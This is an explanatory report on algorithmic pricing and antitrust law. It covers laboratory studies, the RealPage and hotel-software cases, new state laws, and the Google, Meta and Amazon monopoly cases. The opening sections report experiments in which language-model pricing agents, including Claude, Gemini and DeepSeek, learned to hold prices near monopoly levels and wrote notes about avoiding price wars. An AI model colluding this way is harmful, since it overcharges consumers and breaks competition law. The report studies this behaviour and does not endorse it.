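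Prices rose above the competitive level in far fewer than 300 rounds, the length of each run, so the strongest objection to Q-learning, that it learns too slowly, does not apply. Prices also depended on how the instructions were worded. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and another included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

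The models often wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. To test why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with one sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. This test did not depend on the model explaining its own behaviour accurately, which it may not do. The results held when the two firms used different programs, when demand was uneven and when the economists used the newer GPT-5.2.

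Lee extended the test to markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set as low as possible. The profit gain was 79 per cent when all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, 72 per cent with Google's Gemini and 24 per cent with DeepSeek. It was zero with OpenAI's GPT, whose prices rose so high that customers left. When each seller used a different model, collusion was significantly weaker than the average for markets where all sellers used the same model. Other mixtures had no consistent effect. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected, although Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek.

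More capable models may collude more. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models choose rules in their Amazon-style market, the reasoning models produced substantially higher prices than people did, while models without reasoning produced low ones. Fish and colleagues list companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. These experiments took place in the laboratory, and none measured what happened to those companies' prices.

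### Possible, how common and how harmful

The evidence supports the claim that programs can learn to keep prices high without instructions or communication. Q-learning programs did so in 2020, and language models have done so since, in markets with up to four sellers. Objections about timing and experimentation limit the conditions in which this happens, but they do not explain away the results for programs that observe a rival's current price and punish its cuts.

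It is still unclear how often pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high in real markets. Werner cites a survey in which 27 per cent of repricing tools for sellers on sites such as Amazon were advertised as self-learning, though advertising is weak evidence. Hillenbrand and colleagues report that simple rules are still far more common in online retail. Of the four field studies, only the German petrol study offers much support for autonomous collusion, and it cannot rule out the other explanations. Schwalbe's judgement that algorithmic collusion was not a relevant concern in 2018 may therefore have been right for most markets, but German petrol margins were probably starting to rise that year.

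The evidence partly supports Ezrachi and Stucke's broader prediction that software would push some markets into tacit collusion. In German towns with two or three petrol stations, margins rose after every station adopted pricing software, and the studies of online shops and Amazon sellers also support the prediction. But it has not been proven that the companies had no contact, either directly or through a common supplier.

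The harm measured so far is moderate for each customer. In the 2021 version of the German study, prices at stations that adopted the software rose by an average of 0.6 cents a litre, or 30 cents for a 50-litre tank. Where an area had two stations and both adopted it, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 a tank. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues in which companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups, the gap between price and cost, faster than other companies. The adopters may have been gaining market power for other reasons. Nobody has a reliable estimate for the whole economy, so it is unclear whether the OECD was right to warn that consumers could suffer substantially.

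## Did antitrust law reach price-setting through shared software?

Some uses of pricing software had already led to convictions and fines before most of the predictions appeared. In Ezrachi and Stucke's messenger scenario, people agree on prices and software carries out the agreement. In April 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to such an agreement and accepted a $20,000 fine. In August 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, a British poster seller, £163,371 over a deal with its rival GB eye, which had reported the deal and was not fined.

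The two British firms had agreed to stop undercutting each other and set up their software to carry out the agreement. GB eye's program undercut other sellers but matched Trod's price if nobody else was cheaper. Trod's program still undercut competitors, but Trod added GB eye to the list of sellers it ignored. Staff complained by email when the software seemed to be breaking the agreement, which gave investigators written proof that the agreement existed. Both camps accepted that existing law covered these cases, so the cases are little help in judging which camp was right.

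### Europe and the Eturas message

Customers of a common supplier may never speak to one another, which makes an agreement harder to prove. Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. It messaged them through the system to announce a 3 per cent cap on their online discounts, then applied it. Agencies could still give bigger discounts, but only by taking extra steps.

A Lithuanian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the agencies had colluded. The judges ruled in January 2016 that sending a message does not prove that anyone read it, but that if an agency knew of the message, a court may presume that it took part in a concerted practice. The agency can rebut this presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or regularly gave bigger discounts. American plaintiffs have to show a conscious commitment to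 a common scheme, which is usually harder than showing that a company knew of the scheme and kept quiet.

Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, thought firms that buy a pricing program are more culpable than the travel agencies that used Eturas, because the firms choose the program and pay for it, whereas Eturas imposed the cap on its agencies. If competitors know that a supplier offers its program to all of them and designed it to reduce competition, a European court could treat the purchase itself as taking part in collusion. Few buyers know how their supplier designed the program, so this condition is hard to meet.

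The European Commission wrote in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that firms remain liable for illegal pricing even when an algorithm sets the price. A shared pricing algorithm is not always illegal, though. In 2018 Luxembourg's competition authority allowed the booking platform Webtaxi to set fares for competing taxi drivers because passengers gained from a more efficient service.

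### How RealPage set rents

The largest cases concern RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to a judge in one case, quoted by the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, RealPage pooled its clients' commercially sensitive data on rents and supply, ran its program on all of it, and sent each client recommended rents for its properties.

Suppose two landlords on the same street have 100 flats each. Each can read the other's advertisements, but neither can see the rents the other's new tenants agreed to pay or how many leases will end next month. A landlord who expects many empty flats would normally worry that the other will cut rents first. A program with both landlords' records can recommend rents based on all 200 flats. Renters alleged that landlords also used RealPage to stagger lease end dates so that fewer flats came onto the market at once.

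The software has an innocent use too. According to RealPage, many owners used to set rents by rules of thumb, so a better program could earn them more without collusion. Economists have found evidence that both collusion and better pricing have affected rents.

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee refused to dismiss their claims. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states brought their own suit in North Carolina. They alleged that RealPage had contracted with competing landlords to pool private data and align their rents, and had monopolised the market for such software. They quoted a landlord who said that using other subscribers' private data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing". In January 2025 the department added six large landlords to the suit.

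RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to use competitors' private data when calculating rents, and to train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, to stop surveying landlords for private information, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. Landlords in the same city may still all use RealPage.

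A second settlement, with the property manager Willow Bridge in July 2026, went further by restricting landlords' direct exchanges of pricing information as well as what passes through the software. The department said that Willow Bridge and other landlords had talked to one another about rents, pricing strategies and the settings they used in RealPage's software. Because the government's case included these ordinary conversations between competitors, RealPage is weaker evidence about software alone than its fame suggests.

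States and cities also pursued landlords. The District of Columbia sued RealPage and a group of landlords in 2023. It later settled with two of the landlords for a total of $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

The renters' class action produced the most money. About 40 landlords and managers agreed to pay a total of $359,925,000 and change their business practices, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The class covers people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

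The court gave the settlements preliminary approval, which allowed the lawyers to notify renters and invite objections. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), citing a filing of 15 October 2026, reports that the court has since approved the settlements as fair and permanently dismissed the claims against the settling companies. That amounts to final approval. Renters have until 29 January 2027 to file claims.

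A settlement of this size suggests that the landlords saw a real risk of losing, but it does not prove that they broke the law, because even a landlord with a fairly good defence might prefer to pay rather than risk triple damages.

### Two hotel cases about one program

Cendyn sells Rainmaker, a program that recommends room rates to casino-hotels. Guests sued the hotels that used it in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, and a federal trial judge dismissed each case. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the Las Vegas dismissal in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, a decision that sets no precedent. In July 2026, however, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*

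| Question | Las Vegas guests | Atlantic City guests |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agreement? | Each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn, added together | An agreement among the hotels, made through Cendyn |
| What happened to private data? | Each hotel supplied it, but the guests did not adequately allege that Cendyn used it to advise rivals | Rainmaker pooled it and used it to advise every hotel |
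| Could a hotel refuse a recommended rate? | Yes, the guests did not allege that it had to accept | Yes, but it needed a special override, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they used it |
| How often did hotels accept? | Most of the time | 90 per cent of the time |

The Las Vegas guests weakened their case by dropping the hub-and-spoke claim on appeal. That left the Ninth Circuit with only the licences, which it regarded as ordinary sales contracts that let each hotel set its own prices. The court added in a footnote that its analysis might change if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) treats the two rulings as largely reconcilable for this reason, while Crowell & Moring's *Room Rate Roulette* (2026) calls them an "arguable circuit split". The footnote supports Arnold & Porter's reading,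 because the Atlantic City guests went on to argue almost exactly what it describes.

The Atlantic City guests also based their case partly on the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel has a strong reason to fill its rooms, even at low prices, because guests gamble. Yet between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 they rented out 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. A former Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion.

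There are other possible explanations. Hard Rock opened its Atlantic City hotel in 2018, which added to the group's revenue and may have left the other hotels with fewer guests. The opening cannot fully explain the change, because most of the older hotels also raised their rates, by between $15 and $60. According to state figures cited in the opinion, gambling fell from about 72 to 55 per cent of casino-hotels' revenue between 2017 and 2019, while rooms rose from 11 to 19 per cent. Hotels that depend less on gambling have less reason to sell rooms cheaply, though higher room rates would also cause part of that shift. The judges did not have to settle this, because at this stage they had to accept the guests' factual claims as true.

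The trial judge had found no allegation in the same Atlantic City complaint that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data, but the Third Circuit judges found several paragraphs that alleged it. They added that requiring more detail would mean expecting guests to explain private software before seeing any evidence about it. How strictly a judge reads a complaint can therefore decide a software case. Neither appeals court decided whether Rainmaker actually uses one hotel's private data to advise another.

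The ruling also weakened two of the defendants' arguments. The first was that the hotels had adopted the software over 14 years, which the trial judge thought inconsistent with a joint plan. The appeals judges replied that a program may become a means of collusion later, as more competitors send it data and the technology improves. The second was that the hotels kept the final say over their rates. The judges held that competitors who agree on prices have fixed them, even if some sometimes depart from the agreement. Holland & Knight (2024) had listed staggered adoption and the freedom to refuse among the reasons earlier hotel claims failed. Holland & Knight (2026) describes an emerging consensus among courts, though not a settled rule, that a claim can survive if competitors pooled sensitive private information and the program used it to recommend prices, and will fail otherwise.

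Trial courts have mostly followed that line, but not always for the same reasons. In 2024 a judge in Washington state let renters proceed with a claim that landlords using Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, had made an agreement that was illegal per se, meaning without proof of its effect on the market. In March 2026 a judge in Illinois dismissed a suit over hotel software supplied by Amadeus. According to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026), several trial courts had dismissed claims about pricing software before July 2026.

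Hovenkamp, by contrast, regards pooled data as an exchange of information, which can be unlawful but often is not. He thinks it becomes price-fixing when the supplier gets each client to commit to the recommended price. For that reason he thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong about the Las Vegas hotels, which could have the program upload its rates automatically and usually followed them. But a hotel might do the same because the advice is good, without promising to follow it or knowing what its rivals have bought or promised. The private-data test is easier to apply, because a court can check what data a program uses. However, it would miss a supplier who persuades every competitor to accept a high price calculated from public information.

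The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the defendants in the Atlantic City case, asked the judges whether petrol stations that use the same formula in an Excel spreadsheet would break the law. The judges thought they would not, because each station would be using the spreadsheet separately. By that reasoning, the German petrol stations would probably be acting legally unless neighbours shared a supplier that pooled their data.

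### Harrington's test for joint adoption

Without messages or pooled data, a plaintiff needs another way to show that competitors adopted a program together. Harrington proposed looking at how their prices change as more of them use it.

He reasons that a hotel deciding for itself whether to buy a pricing program compares its profit with and without it. If the program raised all its users' prices, a hotel without it could profit greatly by undercutting them, so hotels would have less reason to buy it. The supplier therefore does best by keeping the average price at the competitive level and helping hotels charge more on busy nights and less on quiet ones. If the hotels have agreed that all of them will buy or none will, no hotel expects to gain by staying out, and the supplier does best by acting as a cartel manager.

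In the model, a hotel sells

rooms = a − b × own price + d × rivals' average price

where a measures the strength of demand, which varies from night to night, and b and d measure how guests respond to the hotel's own price and to its rivals' prices. If μ is the average of a and c is the cost of supplying a room, independent buyers charge on average

(μ + bc) / (2b − d)

however many hotels use the program. Suppose μ is 100, b is 2, d is 1 and a room costs €10. The average price is then (100 + 20) / (4 − 1), or €40. If the hotels buy jointly, Harrington's formulas give prices that rise with the share of hotels taking part.

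| Share of hotels using the program | Average price if they buy independently | Average price if they buy jointly | Price at the other hotels if users buy jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €40 | €40 | €40 |
| Half | €40 | €45 | €41 |
| All | €40 | €55 | none left |

Harrington considered three possible signs of joint adoption: users' prices rise as more firms join, non-users' prices rise too, and users charge more than non-users. He preferred to rely on the rise in users' prices because non-users may take time to respond, and users may charge less than non-users if their costs are lower.

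Widespread adoption is not itself a sign of conspiracy. In the example, the program is worth twice as much to an independent hotel when all its rivals use it as when none do, so every hotel may buy it without any agreement. A supplier's contract can be better evidence. Harrington thought that an offer to supply the program only if enough competitors also bought it would amount to an invitation to agree, and that a fee that falls as more of them join could have the same purpose.

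To apply the test, an investigator needs to know which firms used the program, what they charged, and how adoption varied between places or over time. The sample has to include periods of ordinary and weak demand, because widely used programs raise prices more sharply when demand is strong, even without an agreement. Early adopters may also differ from other firms, for instance by having higher costs. A supplier that knew about the test could disguise a cartel by holding prices down, but would then earn less from selling the program.

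Harrington cited the German petrol study as evidence that the test can work. But that study's results could have other explanations, such as fast price-matching rules, that involve no joint decision to buy. The test is better at detecting a problem in a market than at proving an agreement, and Harrington wanted courts to combine it with other evidence. He also warned that different models might not support it. A defendant in hotel litigation retained him after he had begun his own study, though nobody with an interest in the litigation paid for it.

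### New laws in California and New York

Before the courts had agreed on this question, California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, with effect from January 2026. The amendment covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using or distributing such software as part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing anyone into adopting a price the software recommends. It also makes suing easier, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by each competitor.

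Hovenkamp thinks the ban on coercion would have changed the result in Las Vegas if the guests could have sued under such a law. This is doubtful, since they did not allege that any hotel had to accept Rainmaker's rates. The easier standard for starting a lawsuit may matter more. Guests filed the first Atlantic City complaint in May 2023 and took more than three years to win the right to see evidence.

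The first large case under the new law soon followed. In June 2026, drivers accused Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven and other fuel retailers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to Kalibrate, a software company, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. Kalibrate's program can send new prices straight to pumps and roadside signs.

New York passed a narrower law in 2025, covering only rented homes. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects rents or lease information from several landlords and uses it to recommend what each should charge. The ban applies whether or not the data is private, so it also covers programs that could survive the test most federal courts now apply. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

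### Was the old law enough?

Ohlhausen predicted that if "a guy named Bob" may not do something, an algorithm probably may not do it either, and that prediction has fared well in the United States. The Third Circuit quoted it and concluded that the guests had a plausible case with Rainmaker as the supposed hub. The RealPage settlements also rest mainly on laws that existed when she spoke. Courts had older precedents for cases involving a common supplier as well. Hovenkamp cites rulings from the 1920s in which the Supreme Court considered whether competitors could pool price information, and sometimes condemned the practice.

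Her prediction has only partly come true so far. No court has ruled after a trial that competitors broke the law by pooling data through a pricing program, and the Atlantic City guests still have to prove their allegations. Antitrust law did reach this conduct, but slowly. Landlords used the software for years before anyone sued. The RealPage class settlement covers a period that began in October 2018, and renters will not be paid until 2027 at the earliest.

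The Justice Department and the renters obtained their settlements without the new state laws, so those laws do not show that the old law failed. But California's easier standard for plaintiffs addresses an obstacle that had kept the hotel guests from getting any evidence.

Ezrachi and Stucke warned that enforcers might be "powerless to intervene". That has not happened with shared suppliers, and they had not expected it to, at least where competitors knew what the supplier was doing. The OECD correctly warned that algorithms would widen the grey area between lawful and unlawful conduct. Two sets of federal judges read the same Atlantic City complaint and disagreed about whether it described an agreement.

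Each of these cases involves either people who agreed on prices or competitors who used a common supplier, and none involves programs that learned to collude by themselves. Harrington wrote in July 2024 that nobody had yet documented such collusion in a real market, and the German petrol study left the question open.

The law on separate programs has changed little since 2016. Hovenkamp still thinks liability depends on what people agreed to do. The California law requires a common program, so it doesn't cover two companies that use separate ones. In Europe, the Commission's boldest case against coordination without private contact concerned container shipping lines that announced price increases three to five weeks ahead. It ended in 2016 with promises from the companies, without a ruling that they had colluded, and it depended on announcements people had chosen to make. The Third Circuit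 judges wrote that they did not disagree with researchers who doubt that existing law is fully equipped for future technology. If two separate programs kept prices high without any contact between their owners, an enforcer in the United States or the EU would still have no agreement to prove.

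## Did the large platforms stay dominant, and did courts and regulators restrain them?

Cases against the large platforms usually depend on proof of monopoly power, not proof of an agreement as in the pricing software cases. Khan was certain in 2016 that a few firms would dominate platform markets, while Ohlhausen was unsure in 2017 whether the leaders would keep their advantages. The leaders of 2017 have stayed ahead in search, online retail and app stores, but a newcomer caught up with them in social media.

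### Search and the arrival of chatbots

The federal court that tried the government's search case against Google found that the company handled 80 per cent of American queries in 2009 and almost 90 per cent in 2020. On phones it had 94.9 per cent, while Microsoft's Bing had 1.3 per cent. In his September 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* on remedies, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that no rival had taken share from Google since the trial and no new competitor had entered the market.

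Petit had expected the large technology firms to compete hard in one another's main businesses. Microsoft tried to compete with Google in search but had little success on phones, and Apple did not try. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, and Mehta found that such payments discouraged Apple from building its own. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, had testified that he couldn't say he disagreed that they had this effect.

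Chatbots are a more serious challenge. No witness described them as a near-term threat to search engines when Mehta heard evidence on Google's liability in late 2023, but the first witness at the spring 2025 remedies hearing did.

Google estimated that in late March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and Google's Gemini app about 140 million. Google has said its search engine handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day, so ChatGPT received about 9 per cent as many queries. This comparison exaggerates the threat to Google Search, since many people use ChatGPT to write or program rather than to look things up.

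Chatbots had only a small effect on Google at that point. Google searches in Apple's Safari browser fell for the first time in 22 years, which Cue thought might be due to chatbots. But Google's American queries rose by 1.5 to 2 per cent after it began putting AI-written summaries above its results. People seldom used chatbots to find a particular website, which accounts for nearly 12 per cent of Google's queries, or to shop, which attracts advertisers. Chatbot use has grown since then, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Google's search revenue was still about 15 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

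Varian argued, as did Lambrecht and Tucker, that on its own, a large store of data seldom protects a company from competition. ChatGPT gives their argument some support, because OpenAI built it and won users without Google's record of what people search for and click on. But OpenAI also asked Google for search results to use in "grounding" (basing a chatbot's answers on current web pages), and Google refused.

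An experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, which Mehta discussed, also supports Varian. They estimated that with Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent and its market share by only about one percentage point. The study covered desktop computers, where Bing already works well. Mehta thought extra data might help Bing more on phones.

These figures support Khan's forecast for search. The sceptics were right that a challenger could come from an unexpected direction, but their doubt about Google's lead would prove correct only if chatbots took much of its search business.

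### Social media and TikTok

Facebook passed 2 billion monthly users in 2017 and now has more than 3 billion, so it has not declined as MySpace did. But TikTok, which arrived in the United States only in 2018, had more than 170 million monthly American users by early 2025. These figures come from Judge James Boasberg's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in the FTC's case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. One set of usage data he considered showed Americans and Canadians spending more time on TikTok than on either Facebook or Instagram, though he gave it less weight because it contained several inaccuracies.

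TikTok got around the network effects that had protected Facebook, because it can entertain people whose friends haven't joined. Users spend more than 70 per cent of their time in the app on a feed of strangers' videos, which software selects based on what each person has watched before. TikTok still needed people who made videos, and data on who watched them.

Meta then copied the idea. Americans now spend most of their time on Instagram watching Reels, which are short videos from strangers. Posts from friends account for 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent on Instagram.

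This supports Evans and Schmalensee's claim that network effects do not guarantee a lasting lead. Their reasoning also holds up, since many people use Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube side by side. They could try TikTok for free without giving up Facebook.

TikTok's success is weaker evidence that newcomers in general can compete. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was already a large company, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it spent close to $1 billion on advertising TikTok in 2018. Khan had argued that a challenger would need investors willing to fund heavy losses. Facebook had already bought two earlier challengers, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Meta, Google (which owns YouTube) and ByteDance account for most of the time people spend on these apps, so "a small number of firms" is still a fair description. Khan's forecast was partly right on this point.

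### Online retail and app stores

Amazon's share of American online shopping appears to have fallen mostly because the way it is measured changed. Khan cited an estimate of 46 per cent for 2016, and a campaign page, Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, puts the share at 37.6 per cent. In 2019 the research firm eMarketer cut its estimate for that year from 47 to about 38 per cent, after Amazon disclosed how much of its sales came from outside sellers. On the revised method, Amazon's share has hardly moved.

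Outside sellers accounted for 40 per cent of the items Amazon sold in 2014 and make up roughly 60 per cent of its sales now. More businesses therefore depend on a site whose owner competes with them, as Khan had feared.

Khan also inferred from share prices that investors expected Amazon and Uber to recover their early losses. That forecast was correct, and both companies became very profitable. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, and Amazon took in about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers paying for better positions on its pages. But more than half of Amazon's operating profit that year came from renting out computing power, which does not depend on shoppers lacking alternatives. The courts still have to decide, among other things, whether the companies' profits come from monopoly prices.

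App stores changed least. In 2017 nearly every new smartphone ran Apple's iOS or Google's Android, and in 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that 90 to 100 per cent of British mobile devices still did. A developer who wants to reach most phone users has to deal with both companies, and in both years each charged up to 30 per cent on many purchases. Competition between Apple and Google for phone buyers gives developers little help, because a customer who has bought an iPhone won't switch to Android to save a few cents on an app.

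### The Google search case

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results. For more than a decade, Google had paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies to make it the default search engine under exclusive agreements. It paid them more than $26 billion in 2021.

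A better search engine might struggle against contracts that make Google the default. The contracts bring Google more queries, and Google learns from those queries which results people find useful. Its results and advertising then improve, so it earns more from each search and can outbid everyone for the next contract. Rivals get too few queries to catch up. Mehta accepted that Google had also succeeded because its search engine was the best, and this became important when he chose a remedy for its illegal conduct.

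| What the enforcers asked for | What Mehta ordered in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A ban on exclusive contracts | Granted, and extended to Google's AI products |
| An end to nearly all payments for distribution | Refused for now |
| A sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| A sale of Android if competition had not improved after five years | Refused |
| Access to Google's search data for rivals | Granted in narrower form, without advertising data |
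| A supply of Google's results and text advertisements to rivals | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | Refused |
| A judgment lasting up to ten years | Six years |

Chrome attracted the most attention because its default setting brings in 20 per cent of American searches. Mehta refused to order its sale for several reasons. In the 2001 Microsoft case, an appeals court held that a judge needs clearer evidence of cause and effect to break up a company than to restrict its conduct. Mehta could not separate the effects of Google's illegal contracts from those of its better product clearly enough to meet that standard. Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to break the law. Over 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the browser depends on Google's systems for functions such as signing in and security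 updates. The government's own economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would move only 7 per cent of the market to rivals.

Google's payments to Apple and others to be the default search engine mattered more. Chipty estimated that ending them would shift 31 per cent of the market, a figure Mehta found too speculative. He accepted that a ban could open up the market, but he thought Apple and others might keep Google as the default anyway because their customers preferred it, which would save Google tens of billions of dollars. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, testified that it could go out of business without the payments.

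Mehta also relied on a forecast. Investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies, and he hoped these companies could outbid Google for the default if they built something better. He noted that judges normally rule on past events and that gazing into a crystal ball was "not exactly a judge's forte". He said he was prepared to reconsider the payment ban if competition did not recover.

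Both sides appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the liability ruling and reverse the decision on default payments. The states told the court that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so the court had not ruled on either appeal at the start of that month.

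The two sides also disagree about how to carry out the order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained the enforcers were demanding measures beyond what Mehta intended.

### Google's advertising business

A second federal case concerned the software that fills advertising space on other companies' websites. A newspaper manages the space on its pages with a program called an ad server. When a reader opens an article, an ad exchange holds an instant auction for the space. Google owns both an ad server, DFP, and the largest exchange, AdX.

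In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in Virginia that Google had illegally monopolised both markets. Websites needed AdX because so many advertisers bought through it, and Google made them use DFP to get full access to it. As a result, newspapers that might have preferred a different ad server stayed with Google's. AdX kept about 20 per cent of each sale for years. Brinkema rejected the argument that Google had also broken the law by buying DoubleClick, from which both products came, and another advertising firm.

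Judge Brinkema's order of 2 September 2026 rejected all three structural proposals, which were to sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reported the ruling while her reasons were still sealed. Digiday reported that at trial she worried that no credible buyer existed for AdX, that a buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review, and that Google's appeals could delay a sale for years while the market changed.

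The court released her opinion two weeks later. Google must connect its products to rival ad servers and to Prebid, a free, open-source system for running advertising auctions. It must also share data and stop favouring itself in bidding. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) called this a significant victory and said the trial had forced Google to make further promises. The department did not get the sale it had asked for, and has left open whether to appeal. Google is appealing, and website publishers are separately suing it for damages, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

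The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in September 2025, when it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own ad exchange and told the company to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest.

### The FTC's case against Meta

The FTC sued Facebook (now Meta) in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. The agency wanted both purchases undone. On 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial, Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. He did not decide whether the purchases had been legal.

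The result depended on which apps belonged in the market. The FTC counted Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the tiny app MeWe. Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, which lowered Meta's share of users' time to about 30 per cent, too low for a monopoly. He also calculated the share without YouTube, because he thought including it was debatable. Meta then had 54 per cent by the FTC expert's measure, down from an estimated 58 per cent in 2022. He cited earlier rulings stating that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a share below 75 per cent.

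Boasberg decided what competes with Facebook by looking at what people do when an app becomes unavailable or less attractive. The evidence included an outage at Meta in 2021, one at YouTube in 2018, India's ban on TikTok, and the half-day in January 2025 when TikTok shut down in the United States under a law requiring ByteDance to sell it. Meta had also paid volunteers to spend less time on its apps. Boasberg concluded that people treat TikTok and YouTube as alternatives. These tests mostly show how people fill their time in the short run, and somebody who watches YouTube during an outage might still miss news of her friends. But this objection is weaker now that people spend only a small part of their time on friends' posts.

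The FTC replied that some people still use Facebook mainly for their friends and that Meta exploits them by showing them more advertisements. Boasberg tested this against Facebook's features. Stories had the most content from friends but fewer advertisements than the main feed, and a new tab that showed only friends' posts had no advertisements. He thought the number of advertisements depended on how new a feature was.

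The length of the case also helped Meta. The FTC had sued under a provision covering a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so it had to show that Meta was a monopolist in 2025, even if its monopoly had been stronger in 2012 or 2014. Boasberg observed that he had not mentioned TikTok in his 2021 and 2022 rulings on Meta's motions to dismiss.

In November 2024 the European Commission found Meta dominant in personal social networks and fined it €798 million for tying Marketplace, its classified-advertising service, to Facebook. The 54 per cent market share that was not enough to prove a monopoly in Washington would let EU courts presume dominance.

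The FTC has appealed to revive its antitrust case against Meta. Meta's response relies on the decline of friends' posts (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October 2026, the FTC was still pressing the court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

### Amazon, Apple and the app stores

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, when Khan chaired the agency. They alleged that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices on other sites, for example by burying their products in search results. A seller who raises prices on Amazon to cover its high fees would then have to charge the higher price everywhere. A judge in Seattle is due to start hearing the case, without a jury, on 29 March 2027, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to postpone the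 trial, Law360 reported in *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

One claim in this case concerns a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. The FTC alleged that Amazon used it to predict which price rises other online shops would follow, raised those prices, and kept them high once the other shops had matched them. The FTC put Amazon's gain at over $1 billion. Amazon says that the program was meant to stop prices from falling unsustainably low and that it dropped the program years ago. Nobody alleges that the other shops agreed to anything. The FTC relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which doesn't require an agreement, so a win would show that American law covers some algorithmic price leadership that the Sherman Act doesn't.

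In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's consumer protection claims that it had signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC and 22 states have since sued Amazon for allegedly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion through the way it set ad prices on its site, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. If the allegation is true, Amazon was overcharging businesses that depend on it, as Khan had expected, but that would not prove that it was recovering earlier losses.

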